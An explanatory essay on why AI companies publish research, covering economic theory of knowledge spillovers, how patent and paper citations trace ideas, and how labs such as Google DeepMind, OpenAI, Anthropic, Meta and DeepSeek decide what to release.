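# Why AI companies publish research, who builds on it, and what the publishing firm gains or loses

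## What it means for an AI company to publish, and how the spread of its ideas is counted

Many companies that build artificial intelligence have research laboratories that publish part of what they find. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers write up their work, such as a new way to train a model or a new test for measuring one, and the company lets them present it at a scientific conference, post it online or give away the code.

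Publishing looks odd as a business decision, because the firm spends money on salaries and a great deal of computing time to produce a finding that competitors can then read for free. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when people outside a firm use its findings without having paid for them. To profit from a finding, a rival also needs staff who can understand and use outside work (absorptive capacity) and whatever else turns an idea into income, such as data, computing power, customers or related patents (complementary assets). The biggest AI companies have plenty of both, so a publishing firm has most reason to worry about them. How much the firm gives up depends first on what it releases.

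### What each form of release hands over

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers referee each paper before the organisers accept it. A conference paper gives the reader a method, a set of experiments and some assurance that an outsider has looked at them. A preprint is the same kind of document, but the researchers post it on a public server themselves, often before any referee has seen it. A technical report is a lab's account of its own model, issued without peer review. The lab chooses what to include and may leave out how it made the model. It may also skip the report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta issued none for Llama 4, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late enough to draw scrutiny from British lawmakers. A blog post usually contains less than a technical report, perhaps a few charts and examples, and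 a reader can check very little of it unless the company links to something longer.

All of these are descriptions, and an outsider may or may not be able to rebuild what they describe. The best direct test, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), is small and covers old papers. The team tried to repeat the experiments in 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. Eight papers needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that had shared data but no code (33%). Badly documented code worked about as well as tidy code.

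Despite the 33% figure, withholding code probably slows a serious competitor more than it stops one. Gundersen and colleagues listed lack of time as a cause in seven of those ten failures, and a competitor with a team of engineers can spend far more than 40 hours. They also mention that a researcher named Raff had earlier reproduced about 63% of 255 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch.

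Sharing code has become normal. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to go through 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They also compared papers with at least one company author to purely academic ones on seven kinds of documentation. They found no systematic difference over the whole period, though academic papers did better up to 2017 and company papers did better from 2018 on.

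The companies may not have become more open. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now send to conferences mainly the work that no longer gives them an edge, and such work is easy to document in full. The data cover only what the companies chose to publish, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Some companies go further and release open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, for anyone to download and run. With the weights, an outsider can test the model, adapt it and build a product on it, but cannot train it again from the beginning without the data and the training method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, did release weights, data and training code together. *The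 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, below the group's average of about 41.

### Publication, patents and secrecy

Publishing is one of three things a firm can do with a finding. It can also patent it or keep it secret.

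A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, normally twenty years from filing. In return, the owner must explain the invention. American law requires enough detail for someone "skilled in the art" to replicate it (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019, *In-Text Patent Citations*). The explanation soon becomes public. In Japan, for example, the patent office automatically publishes applications 18 months after the first filing. Rivals can therefore learn how a patented invention works, but they need the owner's permission to use it. A trade secret requires no disclosure and can last indefinitely, but it doesn't protect the owner against a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

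Publishing a paper reveals the finding and lets everyone use it, but it also protects the firm's own freedom to keep using it. Anything already public when someone applies for a patent counts as prior art, and nobody can patent an invention found there. Some firms publish for this reason, a tactic known as defensive publication. However, a paper can also block the firm's own patent. Arts and Melluso note in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* that American law gives inventors up to 12 months to apply after going public, and that inventors can also file first and publish shortly afterwards. The same work can therefore appear in both a patent and a paper, known as a patent-paper pair.

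A firm rarely has to treat every part of a project the same way. It might publish the design of a model, patent one application and say nothing about the training data. This deliberate mixture, called selective revealing, makes the spread of a company's ideas harder to follow because only some parts of the project become public.

### How researchers follow an idea

The simplest way to measure how a firm's ideas spread is to count the later papers that cite its paper. Follow-on research is work by outsiders that builds on the paper, and the spillover pool is the growing set of papers that cite it. Citation counts are some evidence of other researchers' interest, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone made a product.

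One can also count over several generations, adding the papers that cite the citing papers, and so on. This captures indirect influence, but the connection weakens with each step. Arts and Melluso looked at patents that reuse a technical term and checked whether each one cites the paper in which the term first appeared. Only 0.34% did, while 1.25% cited another paper that cites the original, so the extra step found nearly four times as many links. It also let in more coincidental links. Direct citations were 67 times as common in these patents as in similar patents that did not use the term, while indirect citations were only 17 times as common.

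Most studies trace research into inventions through patent-to-paper citations, which are references in patents to scientific papers. The front page of a patent lists prior art, because American applicants must disclose anything they know of that bears on whether the invention is new. The body cites papers to help explain the invention and how to make it. Bryan and colleagues compared the two sets of citations for articles in 244 journals. Only 24% of front-page citations also appeared in the body, and 31% of those in the body appeared on the front page, so a study that uses one list misses most of the other. Extracting the references is now less of a problem. *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, a dataset with nearly 16 million citations from the body text of American and European patents, reports 99.4% accuracy at a coverage of 87.6%.

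The last method ignores citations and compares the wording of papers and patents. Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation*, did this for AI, pairing each of 3.5 million papers with the most similar of 2.4 million patents, all from 1960 to 2020. But every paper is matched with a patent, even if no knowledge passed between the two, and similarity doesn't show in which direction any knowledge went. Arts and Melluso try to avoid both problems by tracing particular terms to the first paper that used them.

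In an invented example, Firm A publishes a paper in 2019 on training speech recognition with fewer recordings. In 2021 a university group publishes a paper that cites Firm A's and makes the method work in noisy rooms. In 2023 Firm A applies for a patent on a voice assistant for cars. The application cites the university paper but not Firm A's own.

A university paper cites Firm A's paper, and a Firm A patent cites the university paper. This is spill-in, in which knowledge leaves a firm, outsiders extend it, and the firm then uses the result. Someone who counts only direct citations to Firm A's paper will find one from a paper and none from patents, and might conclude that the work never led to an invention. Tracing the patent's citations back one more generation reveals the connection. If a competitor, Firm B, also patents something that cites the university paper, the spillover pool has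 contributed to a patent at each firm. An analyst who wants to know whether Firm A benefited from publishing then has to weigh its own patent against Firm B's.

A reader also can't tell from the patent whether Firm A's engineers learned the noisy-room method from the university paper, or whether they worked it out themselves and a lawyer later found the paper and listed it to be safe.

### How often the citations mislead

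Arts and Melluso collect results from surveys of inventors, which suggest that such empty citations are common and that missing ones are too. Among patents whose inventors said they had relied on science, 30 to 65% cite no paper. Roughly 50 to 70% of the papers that patents do cite were not important to the invention. For any single company paper, having one patent citation or none is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone used it.

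The 30% figure and the finding that half of the cited papers were unimportant come from a small sample. *Sources of inspiration?* (Callaert, Pellens and van Looy, 2013) drew on interviews with 33 inventors in Belgium working in nanotechnology, biotechnology and the life sciences. *The Use of Science for Inventions and its Identification* (Nagaoka and Yamauchi, 2015) covered a larger sample of 843 Japanese inventions first filed between 2003 and 2005, and found citations to be a less reliable guide to scientific sources. Only 17% of the inventions with an important scientific source had that source mentioned anywhere in their applications (37% if unclear cases are included). Of those that cited any literature, 82% cited only unimportant items (61% if unclear cases are excluded).

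The law accounts for much of this. In Nagaoka and Yamauchi's example of a new drug, the applicant has to show that the molecule differs from earlier ones, and so cites those. The research that identified what the drug should act on may have made the project possible, but it has no bearing on whether the molecule is new.

Bryan and colleagues reasonably argue that citations in the body of a patent better reflect what inventors used, since inventors often write much of that text themselves. *Toward a better understanding of front-page and full-text patent references to science* reports a pilot survey of 122 inventors with American patents from 2016 that only partly supports this. The inventors knew the papers cited in the body better, but they called 19% of the front-page papers crucial to the invention and only 6% of those in the body. Few of the differences were statistically significant,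 so the question is open.

Arts and Melluso add a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. Of the American patents granted between 1976 and 2023, 96% contain at least one term that first appeared in a scientific paper, but only 22% cite a paper. That gap exaggerates the problem of missing citations, because the borrowed ideas are on average 46 years old, and a patent that mentions polypropylene isn't expected to cite the chemist who named it. The cases where the inventor must have known the source are more telling. When an inventor had cited the paper in an earlier patent, the new patent cited it 56% of the time. When the inventor had cited it in an earlier scientific article, the figure was 26%. Inventors who had written the paper themselves cited it in only 36% of cases, which matters for measuring what a firm gets back from its own research.

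None of this evidence is specific to AI, where there are probably fewer citations to count. In Nagaoka and Yamauchi's sample, biotechnology inventions cited an average of 14.8 pieces of literature, while information technology inventions cited 0.3. With so few citations, a handful of patents can change the results.

Much of the use of AI research never appears in patents. A company can read a rival's paper, train a better model with the method and sell access to the model online without patenting anything, and a trained model has no reference list. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a count of patents would miss most of that use. If a lab improves a published method and keeps the improvement secret, there may be no public trace at all. Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power,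 the main ingredients of a model, are among the subjects developers disclose least about. Patent counts also make companies that patent a lot seem to have learned more from other people's papers than companies that simply build products.

Patent citations also appear late. A patent application can stay secret for 18 months, while Mozilla estimates that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. By the time the first patent to cite a paper becomes public, competitors may have used the paper's method in several models and switched to a different method.

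## What a firm gains and loses by publishing

Competitors can use a published method long before anyone could trace its use, so a firm needs good reasons to publish. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of companies that publish scientific papers and sorts their motives into five groups. Access to outside knowledge and resources comes up most often, in 35% of the studies, followed by hiring and keeping researchers (34%), reputation (27%), patent strategy (21%) and help in selling products (17%).

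The percentages are a poor guide to how much each motive matters. They count studies that mention a motive, sometimes only by citing someone else, and 42% of the studies mention none. Most of the firm-level studies cover a single industry, typically one like pharmaceuticals or chemicals, so an AI company may weigh the same motives differently.

### What the firm can get back

Publishing helps a company hire researchers. Many of them want to publish, because papers earn them respect in their field and help them find their next job. A company that allows it can recruit people who might otherwise stay at a university, and can sometimes pay them less. Papers also help managers judge their current staff. A manager often can't tell whether a specialist's work is good, but referees and later citations provide an outside opinion. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) quotes a former employee of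 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, who wrote that Google for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. However, publishing also shows rivals whom to hire.

Publishing also gives a company's researchers access to what academics know but haven't written down, such as early results, spare data and the tricks that make a method work. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called basic research an admission ticket to these networks. Academics share more readily with people who share back, and Rotolo and colleagues cite work suggesting that they may shut out companies that don't. However, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that abstract advances in public science have little or no effect on companies' own research, while the people universities train do make firms more innovative. If the same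 is true in AI, much of the value of access to academia comes from meeting people to hire.

Firms can publish as part of a patent strategy. The best-known tactic is defensive publication, where a firm publishes a finding so that others can't patent it. In 1994 the drug company Merck released data on human gene sequences, which prevented others from patenting genes it needed for its work on heart disease. A firm can also patent its central invention and publish the obvious extensions, which makes it harder for rivals to patent improvements around it. Researchers have tested patent strategy less than any other motive for publishing, and 44% of the studies that discuss it are purely theoretical.

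Reputation matters because investors, customers and possible partners usually can't judge research themselves. Acceptance by a good journal or conference shows them that experts found a paper credible, which an unrefereed technical report can't do as well. Papers can also help a company sell a product. Drug companies use them to persuade regulators and doctors, and one study cited by Rotolo and colleagues found an average of about 19 publications and 23 patents for each new drug in its sample. This motive is probably weaker for AI companies because most don't have to satisfy a similar regulator, though a paper with strong test results may still impress a business choosing a model.

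A company can also steer outside research by publishing a problem and a partial solution, which academics then develop at their own expense. Rotolo and colleagues treat this as a form of access to knowledge, but unlike other forms, it benefits the company only if its ideas spread. Shvadron points out that paying academics to change topics is costly, whereas a paper attracts people who already work on something close. He compared the wording of papers that cite corporate research with that of the same authors' previous papers, and found that the citing papers were closer to the company's work. The authors may already have been moving toward those topics, but the result is consistent with companies being able to steer academics.

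His main example is from 1986, when two IBM researchers, Müller and Bednorz, found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Authors outside IBM wrote 6,166 papers that cite theirs. Sixteen IBM patents cite the original paper, and 563 other IBM patents cite the outside research that followed. Shvadron estimates that the first group was worth $146 million to IBM and the second $1.9 billion. IBM would surely have made some of the later inventions anyway, so the second figure far overstates what it gained from outsiders.

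The same discovery also provides an argument against publishing. A former Bell Labs researcher observed in 1995 that groups at several other institutions, including Bell Labs, had made important further discoveries within weeks. Those discoveries gave IBM more to build on, but if the material had become a big business, IBM would have had to share the profits with whoever held the patents on them. He contrasted this with photocopying, which interested other institutions so little that Xerox could patent a whole range of related techniques by itself.

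### Managers who want secrecy and scientists who want to publish

A firm might publish even if it got none of these benefits directly, because its scientists want to. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models this as a bargain between one firm and one scientist.

The scientist cares about the wage, *w*, and about recognition, which grows with the amount disclosed, *d*. If each unit of disclosure is worth *b* to the scientist, the job is worth *w + bd*. The firm earns a high profit, Π, if it has the market to itself and a much lower one, π, if a competitor enters. Disclosure raises the probability of entry, *F*. After paying the wage and the cost of the research, *k*, the firm expects to earn

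Π − *k* − *w* − *F*(Π − π).

The two sides choose the level of disclosure that maximizes their combined benefit, then divide that benefit through the wage. They add disclosure until the recognition from a little more is worth only as much as the profit the firm expects to lose from it. In symbols, they stop where *b* equals (Π − π) times the increase in *F* from one more unit of disclosure.

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a finding raises the chance of a competitor entering by one percentage point, and that entry would cost the firm $50 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $500,000. If the scientist values publication at $600,000, the firm can agree to publish in exchange for a $550,000 pay cut, which leaves each of them $50,000 better off. But if entry would cost the firm $500 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million, far more than the scientist would give up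 in pay. Under this model, firms publish less when a lead over competitors becomes very valuable, as it has in AI, unless researchers start to care much more about publishing.

Gans and colleagues show that a firm usually risks less by publishing a paper if it holds a patent, because the patent has already revealed some of the same information and may keep imitators out. Stronger patents can therefore lead to more publishing, which is consistent with how common open research is in the pharmaceutical industry, where patents are strong. The result is less certain when they add a second generation of researchers, because a detailed paper may help those researchers manage without a licence. A firm that hopes to sell licences then has a reason to publish less. A patent probably offers little of this protection for an AI method that a company uses inside its own systems, because a rival's use of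 the method would be hard to detect.

By design, the model leaves out every direct benefit to the firm from openness except the lower wage. If a firm would publish under these assumptions, outside improvements or a better reputation would give it more reason to do so.

### Sharing the parts that rivals can't fully use

The bargaining model covers how much a firm discloses. Joachim Henkel (2006) and Oliver Alexy and colleagues (2013) developed the idea of selective revealing, in which a firm chooses which parts to disclose. It gives away the parts that outsiders can improve and keeps the parts it needs to make money. Much of this literature grew out of open-source software, where companies release some of their code and receive useful contributions from people they don't employ.

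Publishing is most attractive when a firm doesn't know who could help it and finding out would be expensive. It lets people who can help come forward, and it commits the firm to less than a formal alliance would. It may also encourage competitors and suppliers to share their own work. Rotolo and colleagues cite the suggestion that firms could enforce such sharing by pausing their own disclosures when others take without sharing. That seems hard to do in AI, since a lab that stops publishing also withholds its work from the labs that had been sharing.

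Selective revealing works only if the part the firm keeps is hard to replace. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when imitators are hard to stop, the profit from an invention tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, who may not be the inventor.

In the 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, PARC, was among the most inventive in the world, but Xerox failed to turn many of the lab's discoveries into products, and Apple, Microsoft and 3Com often benefited instead. Xerox did better with the laser printer, largely because it was closer to the company's existing business. Inventions like it earned Xerox enough to recover what it had spent on PARC, at least for a time.

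*Profiting from Artificial Intelligence* (Hartmann, 2020) and an article by Hartmann and Henkel from the same year apply the argument to AI companies. Corporate research in AI was growing quickly while corporate science as a whole was shrinking, and Hartmann proposes that data partly explains the difference. A method that learns from examples is most valuable to a company that has many of them. If a search or social media company publishes such a method, a competitor gets the method but not the billions of user records that make it profitable. Hartmann's case studies and surveys support the view that data can give a company an advantage, but only for some kinds of product.

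That work predates the commercial boom in large language models, which are trained heavily on public text. Private data probably protects a publishing lab less than it did, and computing power may now provide some of that protection. A competitor can read how to train a very large model and still lack the chips to do it. But the protection from computing power may not last as long, because competitors can buy chips but not another company's user records.

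### What it costs when rivals use the research

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) is the largest study of what firms lose by publishing. It covers about 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. The details below come from the paper's March 2020 manuscript.

Their model has two competing firms, only one of which does research. The research makes it cheaper for that firm to develop new products, but it also makes development cheaper for the rival. The first firm decides how much research to do, then both decide how much to innovate, and finally they compete for customers. The firm keeps adding research until the last unit just breaks even:

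savings on its own development − profit lost because the rival innovates more − cost of the research = 0.

A firm is therefore worth less when its rival learns more from the firm's research, and in most cases worth more when it makes better use of the research itself. The theory doesn't determine whether a rival's learning leads the firm to do more or less research. Normally the firm would do less, but if the rival's new products push it to innovate harder, its own research may become more useful, and it might do more.

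Arora and colleagues compared how much 3,807 listed American manufacturers used their own research with how much rivals used it. They measured a firm's own use by how often its patents cited its papers. For rivals' use, they counted citations from other firms' patents, giving more weight to firms that sell in the same markets. Among firms with at least one cited paper, a firm's papers received an average of 3.9 citations a year from its own patents and 8.6 from other companies' patents. The weighting reduces the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the outside use is by companies that compete little with the publishing firm.

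This could matter a great deal in AI, which has uses in almost every industry. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) says technology companies contribute to open-source AI because AI has more uses than any single firm could exploit. Arora and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that when findings apply more widely, a firm's patents cover a smaller share of the uses and more of the value goes to others. These could both be true, since breadth favours publishing much more when the other users are hospitals and car makers than when they are other AI labs.

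The estimates mostly agree with the model. Market value relative to assets was higher for firms whose patents cited their own papers more often, and lower for firms with more citations from rivals. When a firm's rivals cited its papers 10% more, it later published about 0.8% fewer papers, or 1.5% fewer by the method described below. When its own patents cited its papers 10% more, it published a little under 1% more. The link with internal use came entirely from citations to recent papers and from the firm's better patents. The link with rivals' use was strongest four or five years later, which is a long time in AI.

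Simply comparing rivals' citations with a firm's market value can mislead, because a promising field attracts more research from everyone, and rivals' citations then rise along with the firm's own output and value. Arora and colleagues therefore used tax credits for research and development, which vary between American states. A credit that makes research cheaper for a firm's rivals leads them to patent more, even if the firm's field hasn't become more promising. With this method, the estimated loss of market value associated with 10% more rival citations rises from about 0.4% to about 4%. They calculate that about 0.6 of a citation from the firm's own patents offsets one from a rival's.

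The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Arora and colleagues do not claim that the relationships are causal, and the tax credits do not correct the estimate for internal use. Tax credits also make rivals stronger in general. In the same data, firms are worth less when their rivals hold more patents, whether or not those patents draw on the firm's papers, so the 4% probably includes some effect of ordinary competition. In the simpler comparison, holding rivals' own patents and papers constant reduces the loss from 0.4% to 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The sample is limited to manufacturers, which probably excludes companies such as Google and Facebook, and the data end before the boom in language models.

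According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), companies' patents were as likely to cite rivals' science as their own firm's in 1990, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' science. Over that period, the tendency to cite a company's papers rose by about 350% among its rivals and about 150% within the company itself. The number of papers companies published per dollar of sales fell by about 60%.

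Arora and colleagues estimate that the change in who uses corporate research could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications. That looks too high, because they seem to have multiplied the effect of a small change by 350%, whereas such effects compound. With compounding, greater use by rivals reduces publications by about 20%, and greater internal use brings the net reduction down to about 13%. Rivals' use could still be one cause of the decline, but other causes would have to explain most of it.

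These findings are also hard to apply to the decision to publish, because Arora and colleagues measure a firm's research by its papers and can't see research it kept to itself. If a firm publishes fewer papers after rivals start using them, it may have cut its research or kept more of it private. Spending figures suggest that at least part of the long decline was a real cut, since research fell from over 31% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. But national totals can't show how any one firm reacted to its rivals.

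The difference also affects what counts as a gain. A firm deciding whether to pay for research should include the products it hopes to make from it. Once it has done the research, it can make those products whether or not it publishes. It should then count only the gains from publishing itself, such as recruits, outside improvements and reputation, and weigh them against the advantage the paper will give its rivals. Arora and colleagues didn't estimate how the two compare.

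### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI lab has found a cheaper way to train models and earns an extra $10 million for every month that it alone has the method. If it doesn't publish, its rivals will discover the method in 12 months. If it publishes, they will have the method working in nine months, because they still have to test it and adapt their systems. Publishing therefore shortens the lab's lead by three months, which costs it $30 million.

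In return, the lab expects to gain $15 million from easier recruitment, $20 million from outsiders' improvements and $5 million from customers who are impressed by the paper. The gains of $40 million exceed the loss, so it should publish. In general, it should publish when

gains from publishing > monthly value of the lead × months of lead lost.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves the gains at $40 million.

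| Situation | Months of lead lost | Loss per month | Total loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals need nine months to copy the paper | 3 | $10 million | $30 million | Publish, by $10 million |
| Rivals need only four months | 8 | $10 million | $80 million | Keep secret, by $40 million |
| Rivals need four months but lack computing power | 8 | $3 million | $24 million | Publish, by $16 million |
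| Rivals need four months, but would discover the method themselves in five | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | Publish, by $30 million |

If rivals can copy the method faster, secrecy becomes the better choice. If computing power is scarce, publishing is better again, because the method saves significant money only on enormous training runs and the lab owns most of the machines that can handle them. Rivals can still use the published method on smaller models, but this costs the lab only $3 million a month.

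The last row shows that publishing can make sense even when rivals are fast. A lab loses more by publishing if rivals can copy its work quickly, but if they are about to make the same discovery anyway, secrecy protects little and the lab might as well take the credit. Several AI labs often work on the same problems with similar tools, so a manager needs to know whether rivals are quick to copy or already close to the same result, which is hard to judge from outside.

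The lab could also delay publication. Suppose that rivals can copy the method in four months with the paper and would need 12 without it. If the lab publishes after six months, rivals have the method in month ten instead of month 12, and the lab loses two months of its lead, or $20 million. Even if the delay reduced the gains from publishing from $40 million to $30 million, the lab would still end up $10 million better off than if it never published.

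The $20 million from outside improvements is the least certain number. Shvadron found that when American companies' patents cited outside research that built on the companies' own papers, the citation came on average eight years or more after the original paper. AI research moves faster than most of the fields in his data, but a lab would be rash to count on that money within a year or two. Without that money, the gains fall to $20 million, and the lab should keep the method secret even in the first row.

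The example also treats the rivals' policies as fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a country where every lab publishes its findings about AI capabilities at once, so no lab can get ahead by discovering something first. All the labs also face the same danger from more capable systems, and each takes full account of how much its own research adds to that danger. With three labs, research can fall to the level they would choose if they coordinated, well below where it would stay if only the contest between them were removed. A lab that keeps some findings private has a reason to speed up again. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who could read all the papers without publishing anything.

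## How AI labs decide what to release and what to hold back

Several people with different concerns have to agree on what a lab does with a paper. They can clear it as it stands, delay it, take parts out or block it.

AI labs say little in public about how they decide what to release. A few have published general policies, and some current and former employees have described the process under their own names. Much of the other available information comes from journalists quoting anonymous staff.

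### Who reviews a finding

Google has given one of the fuller official descriptions of how a lab reviews papers before publication. In December 2020 Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, published an email he had sent to staff during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for such reviews, and that a team from different parts of the company had read the paper. According to Dean, the team decided that the paper fell below Google's standard because it left out relevant research. Later that month Reuters reported that researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on sensitive topics, such as classifying people by race or political affiliation.

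Internal review is partly ordinary quality control, but it also gives people who aren't scientists a say in what scientists write. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher, explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, after seven years at the company. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published his recent work only by forcing it through, regardless of the rules. He also argued that scientific papers shouldn't be hedged like legal briefs, which suggests that reviewers had been changing the wording of papers as well as deciding whether they could be published. Carlini kept the details of his complaints private and was about to join a competitor, but he had been through the process many times and put his name to the account.

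Smaller companies have been more open about what they leave out. For *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) interviewed research leaders at several of them. ServiceNow, which sells software to businesses, is less likely to publish about technology it is building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own datasets with public ones, and it sometimes applies for intellectual property protection first. Readers therefore get a method that works on public data, but not the data they would need to judge how well it works for ServiceNow's customers.

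Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, told Hemmadi that it holds back the private data behind its models and some performance improvements, for business and safety reasons. But it gave away Aya, a model that handles 101 languages, and the datasets used to train it. Thousands of independent researchers helped build Aya, and Cohere says lessons from the project improved its commercial models in languages such as Arabic and Korean. The company shared the work it needed outside help with, much as the theory of selective revealing would predict.

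Richard Socher, the head of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that publishing makes sense for a startup only once it is profitable. The gains from a paper arrive slowly, and a young company may run out of money before they do.

### From open publishing to the GPT-4 report

In the 2010s, these reviews held back relatively little research. American technology companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities by offering them higher pay and the freedom to keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*). Google published its paper on the transformer during this period, in 2017. OpenAI then used the design to build the models behind ChatGPT, which became a serious competitor to Google.

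OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to share its work widely. In its April 2018 charter, it wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter gives no commercial reason for holding research back.

The first prominent case was GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. In an approach called staged release, it then put out larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after watching for misuse and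 finding no strong evidence of it.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model gave at most a few months of protection. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They got most of what they needed from the published paper. Training a frontier model now costs far more, so withholding the weights today would stop most individuals for longer, though not a rival lab.

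In March 2023 OpenAI held back much more with GPT-4. Its technical report contains many test results but leaves out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, and said it planned to share more with outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, although he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

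By February 2024, according to Albergotti, other leading companies were also asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, and the executive's expression made clear that it would not. Daniel Zhang of Stanford said in the same article that large companies still published many papers, but that the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Counting papers would therefore not show the change in what companies disclosed.

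### What the main labs do now

The best-known account of Google DeepMind's publication rules comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists in April 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

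Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same report, that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. Seven sources and Carlini's separate account make it believable that DeepMind generally tightened its publication rules. But the exact length of the embargo depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources, and it isn't clear whether the rule still applies.

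A six-month embargo would let DeepMind keep much of the advantage from a method and still take credit for the idea, as in the earlier worked example of a delayed paper. Going by Mozilla's estimate of how closely downloadable models follow closed ones, competitors will often have caught up with the method by the time DeepMind explains it.

Google has been slow to release some of the documents it promised. At an international summit in 2024, it committed to reporting publicly on its models' abilities and risks. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that a simplified six-page card appeared three weeks later. Google called the March release a "preview", although anyone could already use the model.

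Anthropic decides whether to publish research based on its subject. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it generally doesn't publish work on making AI systems more capable because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. A year later, it told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Anthropic could sincerely hold both reasons for withholding this work.

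Carlini heard much the same when he spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff before he joined. He concluded that the company doesn't regard training the best models or designing products as research, and so doesn't publish that work, but that it treats safety as a shared problem and publishes what it learns. He added that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. Anthropic's public commitments are narrower than the promise to publish all safety research. In its list of voluntary commitments, the company says that it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research.

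OpenAI still publishes technical results and safety research but says very little about how it builds its leading models. It has also returned to staged release. In September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had held back the entire largest GPT-2 model, but it could offer Astra to the public and restrict one kind of use because customers reach Astra through OpenAI's own servers.

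In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier because it published its research and released the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that July that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't undercut its income. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In July 2026 Meta still backed an industry letter urging governments not to restrict open weights (Quartz 2026).

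The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish more about their methods than most American labs do and release the weights of many of their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead in a fast-changing technology. He said that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and that the company lost nothing by publishing, because engineers take pride in having others build on their work. This commercial argument for openness relies on the same recruitment and reputation benefits found in older industries.

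DeepSeek and Alibaba both limit what they release. DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 but not the training data. It later submitted the work to the journal *Nature* and added information about the model's safety and the kinds of data it had used, in response to the referees. Referees can get answers that a lab might leave out of its own technical report. Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025.

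### Publishing what an unreleased model discovered

In late 2026 labs began publishing major results in mathematics and computer science that their unreleased models had found. These papers describe the results in detail but disclose little about the models.

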